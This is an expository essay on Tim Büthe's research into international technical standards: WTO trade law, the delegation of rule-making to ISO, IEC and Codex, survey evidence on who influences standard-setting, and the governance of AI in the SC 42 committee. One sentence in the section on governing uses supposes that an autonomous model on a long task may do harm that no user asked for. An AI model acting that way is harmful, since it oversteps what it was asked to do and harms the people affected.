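# Tim Büthe on technical standards as instruments of AI regulation

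## What standards are and how world trade law gave them force

Tim Büthe is a political scientist who has held the chair for international relations at the Technical University of Munich since 2016. He studies who writes the technical rules of the world economy and who benefits from them. His TUM profile puts "technical" in quotation marks because he treats writing such rules as a political activity with winners and losers. Governments now look to standards bodies for much of the detail of AI regulation, which has made the question topical again.

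### Standards and the bodies that write them

A technical standard is a published specification for a product, a process or a management system. It may set the dimensions of a plug, the maximum pesticide residue on an apple, or the steps a company takes to track the risks in its software. Nobody has to follow it unless a law or a contract gives it force. In world trade law, a technical regulation is a legally binding rule on product characteristics, and its content can be the same as a standard's. A ministry that wants safe toys can copy a toy standard into a regulation, or refer to it there, and every manufacturer then has to comply. Even without a law, a standard can be hard to avoid if large buyers insist on it.

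Many of the standards used across borders come from two non-governmental organisations in Geneva, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their members are national bodies, one for each country, which can be private associations or state agencies. Each body collects the views of interested parties at home, sends experts to the committees that draft the standards, and casts its country's vote. In 2017, ISO and IEC set up a joint subcommittee on AI, known as SC 42. The trade lawyer Azevedo (2024), in *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*, counted 40 participating and 25 observing national bodies in it. By August 2025 it had published 37 standards and was working on 47 more, according to her later article, *From Transparency to Standards* (2025). One of the published standards, ISO/IEC 42001, describes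 how an organisation should manage the AI systems it develops or uses, and outside auditors can certify that an organisation meets the standard.

Governments have practical reasons to delegate rule-making to standards bodies. Few ministries employ people who know, say, how a pressure valve fails, but companies do, and they usually pay for the time their experts spend on standards committees. A standards body can also revise a specification without waiting for a parliament. And if many countries rely on the same standard, exporters do not have to build a different version of a product for each market, which is why standards became a subject of trade negotiations.

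### The duty and the reward in the TBT Agreement

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947 left domestic regulation largely alone. Büthe (2008) explains in *The Globalization of Health and Safety Standards* that governments would accept freer trade only if they kept control of their own health and safety rules. But as tariffs fell, differences between those rules made up a larger share of the remaining barriers to trade. Governments could not simply negotiate them down as they had tariffs, because most of the rules served purposes other than restricting trade. The 1979 "Standards Code" was a first attempt at a solution, but its wording was vague, its procedure for settling disputes was weak, and only a minority of GATT members signed it.

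The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement) took its place. It entered into force with the World Trade Organization (WTO) on 1 January 1995 and binds every WTO member. According to the WTO's *Technical Barriers to Trade* (2014), the agreement is meant to keep regulations, standards, testing and certification from creating unnecessary obstacles to trade.

Article 2.4 requires a government that plans a technical regulation to check whether a relevant international standard exists or is nearly complete. If so, the government must use that standard, or the relevant parts of it, as a basis for the regulation. It may depart from the standard only where the standard would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to reach a legitimate objective, for example because of the country's climate or a fundamental technological problem.

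Article 2.5 adds an incentive to follow international standards. Under its text in the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, a WTO panel must presume that a regulation creates no unnecessary obstacle to trade if it pursues one of the objectives expressly listed in Article 2.2 and is "in accordance with" relevant international standards. The complaining country can try to prove the opposite. The listed objectives are national security, the prevention of deceptive practices, and the protection of health, safety, animals, plants and the environment.

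A regulation can satisfy Article 2.4 without qualifying for the presumption in Article 2.5. In a dispute over Australia's plain packaging for tobacco, which Azevedo summarises, the panel held that "in accordance with" in Article 2.5 requires a closer match to the international standard than "as a basis for" in Article 2.4. It also held that the government claiming the presumption has to prove that it meets the conditions.

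Both articles take away some of a government's freedom to ignore a standard that its own representatives may have regarded as advice, but neither obliges manufacturers to follow one. The classic example is *EC–Sardines*, decided by the WTO's Appellate Body in 2002. A 1989 European regulation reserved the name "preserved sardines" for a single species, *Sardina pilchardus*, found mostly in the north-east Atlantic and the Mediterranean. Peru exported a related Pacific fish, *Sardinops sagax*. A 1978 standard of the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the food standards body of two United Nations agencies, allowed producers to sell that fish as sardines too if the label added a qualifier such as the region or the species. Peru argued that Article 2.4 obliged the Europeans to use the Codex standard as a basis for their regulation.

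Peru won the dispute in 2002, relying on a Codex standard that delegates had written as a voluntary text in 1978. According to Azevedo, the Appellate Body considered a standard ineffective if it does not accomplish the regulation's objective, and inappropriate if it is not especially suitable for that objective. The Europeans wanted to protect consumers from confusion, and a label reading "Pacific sardines" could do that. The Appellate Body placed the burden of proof on Peru and found that Peru had met it. It also rejected the European argument that a standard counts only if the standards body adopted it by consensus.

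### Büthe on why governments chose to delegate

The Codex has an even stronger position in the sister agreement on sanitary and phytosanitary measures (SPS Agreement), which covers food safety and animal and plant health. For his 2008 article on its origins, Büthe used newly released GATT documents and interviewed most of the agreement's key negotiators by telephone in the summer of 2007.

The SPS Agreement names the Codex as the standard-setter for food, the International Office of Epizootics for animal health, and the International Plant Protection Convention for plants. A national measure that conforms to their standards is presumed legal. A government may choose stricter protection, but if another country challenges the measure, the government must produce scientific evidence that it needed to depart from the international standard. These provisions apply to future standards as well as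 existing ones. Büthe calls this delegation because governments accepted in advance the legal effects of rules that nobody had written yet.

The governments could instead have agreed on a list of existing standards and updated it in later negotiations. Several American and European proposals of 1989 leaned toward this approach, and it remained an option in the drafts until November 1990. Büthe explains the choice to delegate with principal–agent theory, in which a principal (here a group of governments) gains from the work of an agent (here an international body) and gives up some control in return. He finds three such gains in the record. First, the trade negotiators lacked the expertise to write food standards and thought it too cumbersome to approve every revision one by one. Second, agricultural exporters feared that importing countries would lower their tariffs and then block the same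 goods with health rules, and a standing delegation made the promise not to do so more credible than a list that needed regular renewal. Third, delegation moved contentious decisions to specialists, who would take the blame if a standard proved unpopular.

Delegating meant losing some autonomy, and how much governments lost depended on the body they chose. They therefore argued about delegation and about the choice of bodies at the same time. The three they settled on had the support, or at least the indifference, of the United States, the European Community, Japan, the main agricultural exporters and many developing countries, while some of these opposed every other candidate. Büthe doesn't fully analyze that choice, so his article better explains why governments delegated than why they picked these bodies. However, the United States and other exporters preferred bodies that could decide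 by majority, since they expected those majorities to serve them better than the existing situation did.

Büthe agrees that the United States and the European Community were central to the talks, but he does not think the strong simply imposed their standards on the weak. Preferences for or against delegation did not correspond to power, and developing countries broadly supported common standards. The American position also changed with domestic politics. The Department of Agriculture led the delegation at first and negotiated as an exporter would. Regulatory agencies joined later and resisted giving up their autonomy, and their side gained influence after the 1992 elections. The good reputation of international standards among rich and poor countries also helped.

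The new legal force of standards changed the incentives inside the three bodies. Büthe writes that before 1995, a country that disliked a draft Codex standard would often let it pass because it could ignore the standard, which was only advice. After 1995, the same standard could determine whether a country could keep a product out of its market, even if that country had taken no part in the drafting. He says standard-setting became more contentious, and infers that the bodies lost some of the legitimacy they had drawn from their habit of seeking consensus. This is plausible, but he makes the point in footnotes and gives no count of votes or blocked drafts to support it.

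Some governments misjudged what they had agreed to. The European Community lost the *Beef Hormones* case in 1997, largely because it could not scientifically justify a rule stricter than the Codex standard. Büthe finds that developing countries overestimated how much they could shape standards in bodies to which they could send few experts. During the negotiations they had concentrated on vague promises of technical assistance and hardly examined the permanent obligations. He suggests that this may be partly a matter of institutional complementarity, because many of their negotiators came from agriculture ministries that had little contact with the officials who knew the standards bodies. Institutional complementarity is the fit between a country's domestic standards system and the way the international body works.

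Some observers, among them the political scientist David Victor, thought that the SPS Agreement hardly restricts governments that want stricter protection. Büthe replies that such governments must apply the same level of risk to domestic and imported goods and must defend their evidence before a panel, and he lists cases that Japan, Australia, South Korea and the European Community lost. That is a good answer about the law, but lost cases cannot show how often a government weakens a planned rule to avoid a dispute.

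### Which standards count as international

The TBT Agreement has no list of recognised bodies. Büthe's article deals only with the SPS Agreement, but one can infer from his theory that governments will keep competing over who the agent is if that hasn't been settled. Azevedo sees the same risk and calls it forum-shopping, meaning that a government can favour whichever body produces the standards it likes.

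In 2000 the TBT Committee, in which all WTO members sit, adopted a test rather than a list. The test consists of six principles for developing international standards: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to the needs of developing countries. Openness means that the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members can join without discrimination and take part at every stage.

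The Appellate Body applied this in *US–Tuna II* in 2012. Mexico had challenged the American conditions for labelling tuna "dolphin-safe" and relied on a definition from a regional agreement on dolphin conservation. New countries could join that agreement only if the existing parties agreed to invite them. According to the passage that Azevedo quotes, such a body would be open only if countries that expressed interest were invited automatically. The regional definition therefore did not count as an international standard. The ruling also gave the six principles legal weight, because the Appellate Body treated them as an agreement among WTO members on how to read the treaty.

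Azevedo thinks ISO and IEC would pass the openness test. But the test mainly concerns who may take part, and she points out that few countries from Africa, Latin America, the Middle East and South Asia are represented in SC 42. An AI standard could therefore acquire legal weight in countries that did not help write it, much as food standards did after 1995.

### Does the TBT Agreement cover AI?

This part of the argument comes from trade lawyers, not from Büthe's 2008 article. WTO members must notify the TBT Committee of a draft regulation when it may significantly affect trade and either departs from an international standard or covers a subject that has none. Azevedo estimates that by June 2025 members had notified more than 500 measures on digital products, and that about 50 of these led to a "specific trade concern", a formal discussion of one member's measure by the others. These figures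 are rough because she sorted 3,859 search results by hand, and the total includes drones, 5G equipment and connected devices as well as AI.

The best-known case is the EU AI Act, which sorts AI systems by risk and leaves much of the technical detail to European harmonised standards. The EU notified the draft in November 2021. In March 2022 China objected that the definition of an AI system was too broad, and asked the EU to remove market surveillance authorities' power to see source code. The EU replied that a broad definition would still apply as technology changed, and that authorities would have to give reasons before seeing any code. Azevedo finds such exchanges useful but superficial, with little discussion of technical solutions.

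Members risk nothing by notifying too much, so a notification does not prove that the TBT Agreement applies. The agreement covers only goods. A medical scanner that contains AI is plainly a good, but a model that runs on a server abroad and answers queries over the internet looks much more like a service, and the WTO has a separate agreement for services. Azevedo observes that members avoid the question. The notification form lets them choose a product code, and their choices differ. The EU filed its AI Act under information technology, while Kenya filed a code of practice for AI under electrical machinery.

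Even for goods, it is also unclear whether the AI Act is a technical regulation, which has to lay down product characteristics or production methods related to them. Marta Soprana, another trade lawyer, argues that the Act qualifies because it applies to identifiable products, sets characteristics according to risk and is mandatory. Azevedo is less sure, because many of the Act's requirements concern how a provider develops and documents a system, and the Appellate Body has required a sufficient connection between a production method and the product's characteristics. She finds some support for Soprana in a later panel report on palm oil, which accepted that being "renewable" can be a characteristic of a fuel. By the same reasoning, being "low-risk" might be a characteristic of an AI system.

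If the TBT Agreement applies, the EU must use relevant ISO and IEC standards as a basis for its rules or show why they are unsuitable. Azevedo thinks the Act might also qualify for the presumption in Article 2.5, depending on how closely the EU follows those standards. The presumption could cover the Act's safety rules, but it is doubtful for rules that protect fundamental rights, another stated purpose of the Act, because Article 2.2 does not expressly list fundamental rights as an objective.

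## Who gets their way in private standard-setting

The WTO agreements made the standards set by bodies such as ISO and IEC matter more, but they don't explain whose preferences end up in those standards. Büthe worked on that question for about a decade with Walter Mattli, a political economist at Oxford. *Setting International Standards* (Mattli and Büthe 2003) gave a first answer for manufactured goods. *The New Global Rulers* (Büthe and Mattli 2011) extended it to accounting and won the International Studies Association's best book award.

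### Why science often leaves the choice open

Büthe and Mattli oppose the view that experts simply find the best technical solution. The sociologists Thomas Loya and John Boli argued for that view in 1999, and *Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli 2010) summarises their reasoning. According to Loya and Boli, committee members share a scientific training and professional standing that make them fairly independent of governments and employers. On this account, if the problem is clearly defined and the organisation lets members do the work and exchange their findings, they can measure, compare results and agree on the best answer.

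Some of this fits how the committees work. ISO and IEC define consensus as the absence of sustained opposition, and an objection counts only if a national body gives a technical reason for it. Committees have overruled objections that lacked one.

A technical problem can have several good answers. When much of Baltimore burned down in the early twentieth century, fire crews came from Philadelphia, Washington and New York but mostly had to stand by, because their hoses did not fit the city's hydrants. Baltimore's own crews had hoses that fit, at least within their own neighbourhoods. Engineers who agreed on everything about water pressure could still have disagreed about which city should replace its equipment.

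Mattli and Büthe describe such conflicts with a game called the Battle of the Sexes. In a standard version, American and European manufacturers have each built a product their own way, and they rank the possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). If both adopt the American design, the Americans get 4 and the Europeans, who have to retool, get 3. If both adopt the European design, the scores are reversed. If each side keeps its own design, both get 2, and if each switches to the other's, both get 1. Once both sides share either design, neither gains by leaving it. The side that commits to its own design first gets its preferred outcome, because the other does better by following (3) than by holding out (2). In their 2003 article, Mattli and Büthe ask what enables a country's firms to move first.

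In a 2001/02 survey, American companies were less happy with international standards than European companies. Most respondents expected standard-setting to move further to the international level (87% of the Americans and 95% of the Europeans), but only 52% of the Americans agreed that standards should be developed "first and foremost" at that level, compared with 93% of the Europeans. Realists, who explain international politics by the power of states, would not predict this difference. They would expect the strongest state to get its way, and since the United States and Europe are about equally strong in trade, they would expect companies from both to be about equally happy with international standards.

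### Where ISO, IEC and the IASB fit

Büthe and Mattli classify global rule-making by who writes the rules and by whether rival rules compete.

| | One recognised forum | Rival rules compete |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Intergovernmental organisations, or regulators who agree on common rules | National regulators whose rules compete for acceptance abroad |
| Private | ISO, IEC and the IASB | Firms or groups of firms, as with Microsoft Windows or Blu-ray discs |

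The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) is a private body in London. Its International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS) specify how listed companies value and disclose items such as assets, debts and stock options. A company that dislikes one disc format can back another, but one that dislikes an ISO draft has to win inside the committee because there is no comparable rival to turn to.

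### How a domestic system becomes an advantage

A standard in ISO or IEC goes through five stages, from a proposal through successive drafts to a public enquiry and a final vote. The members settle its scope and principles early and the details later, and they return to a completed stage only if they reject the draft outright. Büthe and Mattli write that companies "have to play to win": a company that first hears of a standard at the enquiry stage can still comment on details, but it can hardly change the approach.

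The members also try to accommodate each national body's technical objections, but an objection loses credibility if experts from the same country contradict each other. So a company needs early news of the project from its domestic system and a way to agree on a position with other companies at home.

European countries usually have one main standards body, with layers of committees much like ISO's. This body has good reason to pass news down to the companies concerned. Its committees exist to turn competing preferences into a single national standard, and they can produce a national position for ISO in the same way. The regional bodies CEN and CENELEC give Europeans another chance to settle their differences before an ISO meeting.

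The United States has several hundred standards bodies, including about 300 trade and industry associations and 130 professional and scientific societies. They compete with one another and earn much of their income by selling their standards. News of an ISO project is commercially valuable to them, and they share it only with their members. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) represents the country in ISO, but it has no hierarchy beneath it that could merge these bodies' positions.

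Büthe and Mattli call this difference in fit institutional complementarity. They consider it largely accidental, because the domestic systems took shape long before international standards became so important. They do not claim that the European system is better in general, and they found few systematic differences in how companies rated the technical quality of American and European domestic standards. American companies cannot easily avoid the problem by ignoring ISO, because countries such as India and Brazil increasingly base their regulations on international standards.

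### The survey on product standards

To test the theory, Büthe and Mattli surveyed standards managers and technical experts at companies in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The companies made chemicals, rubber and plastic products, medical devices, petroleum products, or iron and steel. The survey received 1,385 replies, a response rate of 32%, which is about twice what business surveys typically get.

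European firms heard of new standards earlier than American ones. More than 11% of European firms, but under 7% of American firms, usually learned of a standard in the preliminary planning stage. By the public enquiry, the last stage at which a company can influence the text, 83% of European firms and just under 70% of American firms knew about it. The first proposals were also closer to what European firms already did. On a five-point scale of how often a proposal differed from the firm's current practice, American firms averaged 2.42 and European firms 2.06, a statistically significant difference.

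Among the Americans, 73% rated early involvement as important to their success, as did 79% of the Europeans. Büthe and Mattli then estimated how often firms took part, holding constant their exports, switching costs, earlier committee experience and other factors. A European firm was 11.5 percentage points less likely than an otherwise identical American one to take part rarely or never, and almost 7 points more likely to take part often. Firm size made no difference once they had controlled for the other factors.

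They also asked where firms turned for help. About 38% of European firms asked their national standards body to step in at least sometimes, compared with 13% of American firms. Few firms anywhere asked their government, and American firms asked the Department of Commerce even less often than European firms asked their ministries. Büthe and Mattli take this as evidence against the realist view, but it is weaker evidence than the figures on timing because a government can act without being asked.

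### The reverse case in accounting

Büthe and Mattli point out in *The Politics of Nuts and Bolts—and Nanotechnology* that the IASB's procedures also reward early involvement. In accounting, however, the American system fits the international one better. Since 1973 the United States has had a single private body for company accounts, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which is organised much like the IASB. Europe had several national accounting bodies and no equivalent of CEN. If the theory is right, American firms should have the advantage. The book's chapter on this case, *The Politics of Setting Standards for Financial Reporting*, reports that they were "considerably more successful" than European firms when they tried to influence the standards.

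Büthe and Mattli published the underlying survey in *Assessing the IASB* (2008). They sampled 600 to 800 listed companies in each of the United States, Germany, France and the United Kingdom, giving larger firms a higher chance of selection. More than 20% responded, for a total of 749 companies, most of them through a chief financial officer or another senior finance manager. Among respondents who had written comment letters to the IASB, 93% of the Americans but only about half of the Europeans called the letters effective. For testimony at public hearings, the figures were 89% and 40%.

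The survey's results on information do not fit the theory well. By the time a draft was open for comment, 67% of the European firms knew about it, compared with 56% of the American ones. Europeans were also more satisfied with how promptly they heard of new standards. American firms had less reason to pay attention, because only 18% of them in the survey used IFRS, while the European Union already required listed companies to use them. Still, the survey does not show that firms in the better-fitting system heard earlier, which is half of the proposed mechanism.

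The question about where standards should be made raises another difficulty for the theory. Büthe and Mattli attributed Americans' reluctance to set product standards internationally to their disadvantage there. In accounting the Americans had the advantage, yet they were still less likely than the Europeans to favour setting standards first and foremost at the international level (58% against 76%). This result does not refute the theory, because many Americans were indifferent and a switch to IFRS would have meant giving up their familiar domestic rules. But it suggests that companies' enthusiasm for international standards is a poor measure of who is winning.

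In *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy*, published in The Regulatory Review, Büthe and Mattli conclude from the two cases that American interests tend to prevail systematically in financial rules and European interests in product rules. They base this on more than 200 interviews and surveys of more than 2,000 firms.

### Voice, influence and the cost of a seat

Both surveys covered companies, which also supply most of the experts in ISO and IEC. Consumer groups, trade unions and environmental organisations may take part, but committee work requires travel, time and technical knowledge, and few of them can pay for it as companies do. The public also has less protection in international standard-setting than in domestic regulation. Mattli and Büthe (2005) point out in *Global Private Governance* that national regulators make rules under administrative law, while the private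 international bodies hardly even have to keep records.

In chapter 9 of *The New Global Rulers*, Büthe and Mattli were optimistic that modest public funding could help groups that cannot afford to take part in standard-setting to join and stay involved. Funding would address the most obvious obstacle, but their own theory suggests it would not be enough. A consumer association with a travel budget would still need to hear about a project early and agree on a position with similar groups.

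Büthe and Mercy DeMenno's 2022 framework separates voice, the chance to be heard in rule-making, from influence, which means changing the outcome. The accounting survey shows why the distinction is useful. European and American companies could both write to the IASB, but 89% of the European companies that chose not to agreed that they did not expect their comments to affect the standard. So did 77% of the American companies that chose not to, even though the Americans appeared to be the winners.

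The framework belongs to a larger project on reforms meant to widen participation in global finance and health. In a 2024 review of the resulting volume, *Rethinking Participation in Global Governance*, Durkee praised the case studies but found few answers that apply generally. It is much harder to establish whether new seats and consultations changed a rule than to count them.

By 2022 Büthe had become more cautious about public funding. In *Governing AI*, Büthe, Djeffal and colleagues (2022) cite the book's chapter 9 as an example of optimism, then write that newer research has found sustained public participation "much more challenging", even with some financial support. They expect it to be especially difficult where the subject is complex and fast-changing, as AI is, and where the rules have to cross borders. They still accept that citizens without expertise can deliberate usefully about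 complex questions, but they also mention a German study in which most citizens felt they did not understand well enough how AI systems work. The change in Büthe's view is a matter of degree, but it affects what a government should expect from a small grant to a consumer group.

### How well the theory holds up

Reviewers mostly praised the book. A reviewer in the library journal *Choice* called its title misleading because the "rulers" are relatively anonymous groups, and put more weight on the power business has over those groups, both directly and through governments. Büthe and Mattli agree that business dominates the committees, but they think governments play little part.

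A more basic limitation of their evidence on influence is that it consists mostly of what companies said about themselves. A firm may believe that its letter changed a standard when the committee had already decided to make the change. In the accounting survey, the Americans also rated the IASB higher than the Europeans did on almost everything. 75% of the Americans rated its accountability as good or very good, compared with 38% of the Europeans. The Americans' confidence in comment letters may partly reflect this general goodwill. Only 120 Americans answered the question about how often they tried to influence a standard, and 28% of them said they never did, so the American ratings of each method come from fewer than 90 companies. Comparing early drafts with final standards would be a stronger test of influence.

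With only two cases, other explanations are also hard to exclude. In ISO and IEC every member country has one vote in the final stages, which gives Europe dozens of votes and the United States one. The IASB has no national votes, so Europe lacks that advantage in accounting. Voting rules could therefore explain part of the pattern without any difference in how information travels, but not why American firms did better than European ones at the IASB.

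The more recent dissertation *The Politics of International Standardization* relies less on companies' opinions and introduces a new database on how ISO develops its standards. It finds that political, economic and strategic factors drive the process, and argues that standardisation can help a country achieve technological sovereignty. This supports Büthe and Mattli against the view that standard-setting is purely technical, but it gives more weight to the aims of states than they do.

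China is the most important country missing from Büthe and Mattli's surveys, and it has become much more influential in standard-setting since they were conducted. It is unclear what their theory predicts for China. Its member body in ISO is a government agency, and a state hierarchy can spread information and settle a national position quickly, which should help. But if China gains influence this way, its government will be organising the effort, and Büthe and Mattli's account of ISO and IEC gives governments only a small role.

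Lucian Cernat and Hannah Preuss compare European and Chinese influence on African countries' standards in a study forthcoming in the *Journal of World Trade*, which Claussen (2026) reviews in *International Regulatory Geopolitics*. They examined the notifications that African governments sent to the WTO's TBT Committee about telecommunications equipment and construction materials. In telecommunications, more than half of the notifications involved variations on international standards, and 34% involved standards developed in Africa. In construction, 42% involved African standards and 26% European ones. Cernat and Preuss conclude that the EU is doing better than China at getting African countries to adopt its rules.

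That is a useful check on the assumption that China is already ahead, but it covers only two sectors on one continent. The data also leave out many of the cases that matter most for Büthe and Mattli's theory, because a government that simply follows an international standard generally does not have to notify the WTO. Where African rules build on international standards, the notifications don't show whether European, Chinese or American experts shaped them. Claussen raises this point about the United States, whose standards hardly appear in the data, and suggests that its regulators may be putting their effort into the international bodies instead. If that has made them influential in ISO, the balance there has changed since Büthe and Mattli's survey of 2001/02.

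## Büthe on governing AI across borders

Büthe and Mattli published their book six years before ISO and IEC set up a committee on AI. Büthe took up the subject in *Governing AI*, an essay he wrote with four colleagues from fields such as law, business ethics and the social study of technology. It introduces a special issue of the *Journal of European Public Policy*, and its views belong to all five authors. The essay appeared on 4 November 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

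### Why AI is hard to govern

The essay's title compares governing AI to herding cats. Governments struggle to regulate any technology that changes quickly, and AI also learns and adapts on its own, at speeds people increasingly cannot match. Many systems do not reliably give the same answer twice, and a small change in the data can change the answer. The risks also depend on how AI is used, since similar methods can serve mass surveillance or protect privacy.

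Ideally, rules and applications would develop together, because many risks appear only once people start using a technology. But early choices are hard to reverse, so there is little time for trial and error.

Büthe and colleagues also worry about how people behave when they use AI. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, the United States required new oil tankers to have double hulls. Some shipping companies or captains then sailed faster and took more risks, which cancelled most of the hoped-for environmental benefit. A doctor who gets a confident recommendation from a computer may likewise assume that it has considered everything, and take more risks. A technical standard that covers only the system would not address this problem.

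The essay's statements about the limits of AI date from 2022. Büthe and colleagues wrote that AI could solve complex problems only if the task was well specified, and that it might be far from human cognition. They also thought it premature to worry about governing systems that fully match human intelligence. In November 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reported that public models complete some tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours, succeeding about half the time. In the same month, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Fable 5.2 did work at least as good as a professional's on 41% of a set of real freelance projects, up from 2.5% for the best system a year earlier. These results strengthen the essay's point about speed and greatly weaken its reason for putting off the question of more general AI.

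### Governing uses instead of the technology

At the end of the essay, Büthe and colleagues suggest that governments could regulate what people do with AI and punish abuses, instead of restricting the technology. Their example is health data. Many countries strictly limit who may collect, combine and analyse it, partly because an insurer or employer could use AI to calculate a person's health risks and turn that person away. These limits also slow research on rare diseases and the early detection of epidemics. They argue that it might be better to loosen the limits and prohibit the abuses, such as refusing insurance on health grounds. The state would have to enforce these prohibitions vigorously and might subsidise insurance for people at high risk.

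Part of their reasoning is that the harm from holding back a technology is hard to see. Nobody can identify the patients an undeveloped treatment would have saved, whereas a patient harmed by a leak can complain. They offer the idea as a direction for research and accept that it has problems.

The example suits the argument unusually well because refusing insurance is easy to define, an identifiable company does it, and a court can order that company to stop. General-purpose models suit it less well. A company that releases a model able to write software, answer medical questions and operate other programs cannot foresee everything its customers will do with it. In one way this supports governing how models are used, since the hospital or bank that deploys the model knows far more about the particular risks than its maker does.

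But thousands of applications may share a flaw in one model, and the companies that build those applications often cannot inspect or repair the model. Punishment also comes too late for some abuses, such as a cyberattack by someone the police cannot find. And a model that carries out a long task by itself may do something harmful that no user asked for, so there is no abuser to punish. Governing uses is therefore not enough for these models, and their makers need duties too. This fits with the rest of the essay, which accepts that governments must deal with both the general and the specific problems of AI. For particular uses, the authors would reserve binding law for critical applications and leave others to softer rules such as ethics codes.

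### What citizens might leave to experts

Many proposals for regulating AI require it to be explainable. Büthe and colleagues point out that this can mean several things. With great effort, experts can sometimes reconstruct afterwards how a system reached a decision. Predicting every decision in advance is unrealistic for systems that keep learning. If a person had to follow and approve each step as it happened, AI would lose the speed that makes it useful.

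They doubt that legitimate AI needs this much. Most people don't know exactly how their water supply or postal service works, and leave the details to experts as long as someone is accountable when things go wrong. The authors think citizens might come to accept AI on similar terms, but call for more research on when citizens would do so.

Some support comes from Sönke Ehret's study in the same special issue. Ehret asked people in Chile, China, Germany, India and the United Kingdom to compare pairs of algorithms and choose which one to prohibit. In four of the countries, it made no statistically significant difference whether everyone or only experts could understand the algorithm. British respondents clearly preferred one that was easy to explain. The samples were modest in size, made up of volunteers, and skewed toward young and educated people, so the study could have missed a small preference.

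Respondents were also less favourable to algorithms that even outside experts could not understand. This is a problem for the comparison with water, because engineers understand how waterworks operate, while nobody can yet fully explain why a large language model gives a particular answer. Accountability is also difficult if the experts sit on the committees of private standards bodies, which have few obligations to keep records.

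### Why experts cooperate more than governments

Algorithms cross borders as easily as other digital goods. The essay cites Büthe (2022) for this point, apparently his German chapter *De-Globalisierung in der Standardisierung und Governance digitaler Technologien?*, in which he asks whether the standardisation and governance of digital technologies are deglobalising. The chapter appears in a volume on the state of research on deglobalisation.

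In the essay, Büthe and colleagues conclude that some rules for AI may have to be international. They note that technical experts from rival countries, including the United States and China, work together on AI standards, while their governments are much less willing to make agreements. UNESCO's members adopted an agreement on AI ethics in 2021 and advertised it as the first global one, but the United States did not sign it. Governments also want different things from AI. Büthe and colleagues suspect that only a grave crisis would bring broad and deep cooperation, because governments largely failed to cooperate even in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic.

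Nora von Ingersleben-Seip, one of the five authors, tries to explain the contrast in her paper *Competition and cooperation in artificial intelligence standard setting* (2023). She compares technical standards in transnational standards bodies with ethical standards in international organisations. She argues that cooperation depends on who the members are, what the standard is about, and which game-theoretic "game" they are playing. She finds support for all three in an empirical analysis that she calls preliminary.

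The subject might matter because technical standards often resemble the Battle of the Sexes game, in which both sides gain from a common design. But a government that objects to another country's idea of privacy may gain nothing from a common rule.

In von Ingersleben-Seip's contrast, however, the experts mostly deal with technical questions and the governments with ethical ones, so it is hard to tell whether the members or the subject explains the difference. Experts in SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI, have produced a technical report on ethical and societal concerns, which suggests that they can cooperate on ethics too, but the report is an overview and contains no requirements. Technical proposals can also become political. The Dutch think tank Clingendael describes how China's proposal for a "New Internet Protocol" raised international concerns about surveillance in 2019.

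### Who leads the AI committee

Cooperation in SC 42 has survived the rivalry between the United States and China, at least formally. Its parent committee for information technology, ISO/IEC JTC 1, listed both countries and Russia as participating members for a meeting in São Paulo in May 2026. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) records 34 decisions from a meeting in Versailles, all unanimous unless otherwise noted. Such decisions typically approve projects and appointments, so they offer little evidence about disagreements over the text of a standard.

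Americans hold the top posts in SC 42. According to ISO, ANSI runs the secretariat and Wael Diab's term as chair lasts until the end of 2027. Diab has led the committee from the start. ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026) describes him as a vice president of Futurewei Technologies, which the Chinese firm Huawei set up as its American research arm. Officers listed under one country can therefore have business ties to its rival.

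The working groups, where experts draft the texts, have more varied leaders. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) lists the conveners of ten SC 42 groups. Five came from European countries, two from Japan, and one each from the United States, Canada and China. The same page shows that when SC 42 reappointed the editors of eleven projects in October 2020, British experts edited four, German and French experts two each, and Indian, Japanese and Chinese experts one each. None of the editors came from the United States.

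This roughly fits Büthe and Mattli's theory of institutional complementarity. European experts were well placed in the drafting, even though the chair was American. But Europe also has many more national bodies than North America, which could produce the same pattern. An editor nominated by the German body may work for an American company, and the 2020 list leaves out projects that began later. Only a new survey of companies could properly test the theory for AI. Clingendael is less confident about Europe's advantage. In its view, the EU and its member states have struggled to get companies to take part strategically in global standard-setting.

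China's position is harder to explain with the theory. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) cites the country's market regulator, which counts 29 foundational standards and 49 for particular sectors. The regulator organised leading companies and research institutes to work on the foundational standards and coordinated 15 technical bodies for the rest. Büthe and Mattli's account of ISO and IEC gives governments little of this leading role.

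The figures come from state media and cover more than SC 42. They may also include unfinished work, since one of the officials' examples is a smart-city project that has only just received formal approval. Experts from 16 countries are taking part in that project, and leading a project doesn't mean controlling the result.

One of the China-led standards, ISO/IEC 5259-4, sets out a process for managing the quality of data used in machine learning. SC 42 assigned it to its working group on data, whose current and former conveners on the 2024 list are both American. This history supports the claim that Chinese and American experts can work together on technical questions. A Chinese standards official said that EU bodies now use the standard as a reference when they assess whether AI systems comply with the rules (付, 2026, *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准*, in China's *Science and Technology Daily*), but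 the article cites no EU source for this.

### Companies as rule-makers

Companies do much of this work, and their reasons have changed. In the special issue, Auld, Casovan and colleagues write that companies first supported private standards for ethical AI to "oppose and fend off" regulation. These standards let companies keep their autonomy while protecting their reputation. Civil society groups also used them to put pressure on companies directly, without waiting for slow governments.

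More recently, both have tended to "engage and push", bringing their own proposals into government rule-making. Companies have found that governments are better at providing stability and making competitors follow the same rules. A third approach, "lead and inspire", would use private rules as a model for new kinds of public regulation, but Auld and colleagues saw little of it in AI.

The Responsible AI Institute gives its own certification programme as an example of the second approach. It developed the programme with experts convened alongside an alliance of the World Economic Forum, and it takes part in standards work at ISO. Two of the article's four authors worked at the institute, so they had an interest in the success of private certification. Their argument that early standards gain a lasting advantage nevertheless fits Büthe and Mattli's finding that companies have to get involved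 early. Auld and colleagues do not expect the current approach to be stable. A serious AI failure could change what people want from regulation, and costly new laws could lead companies to resist again.

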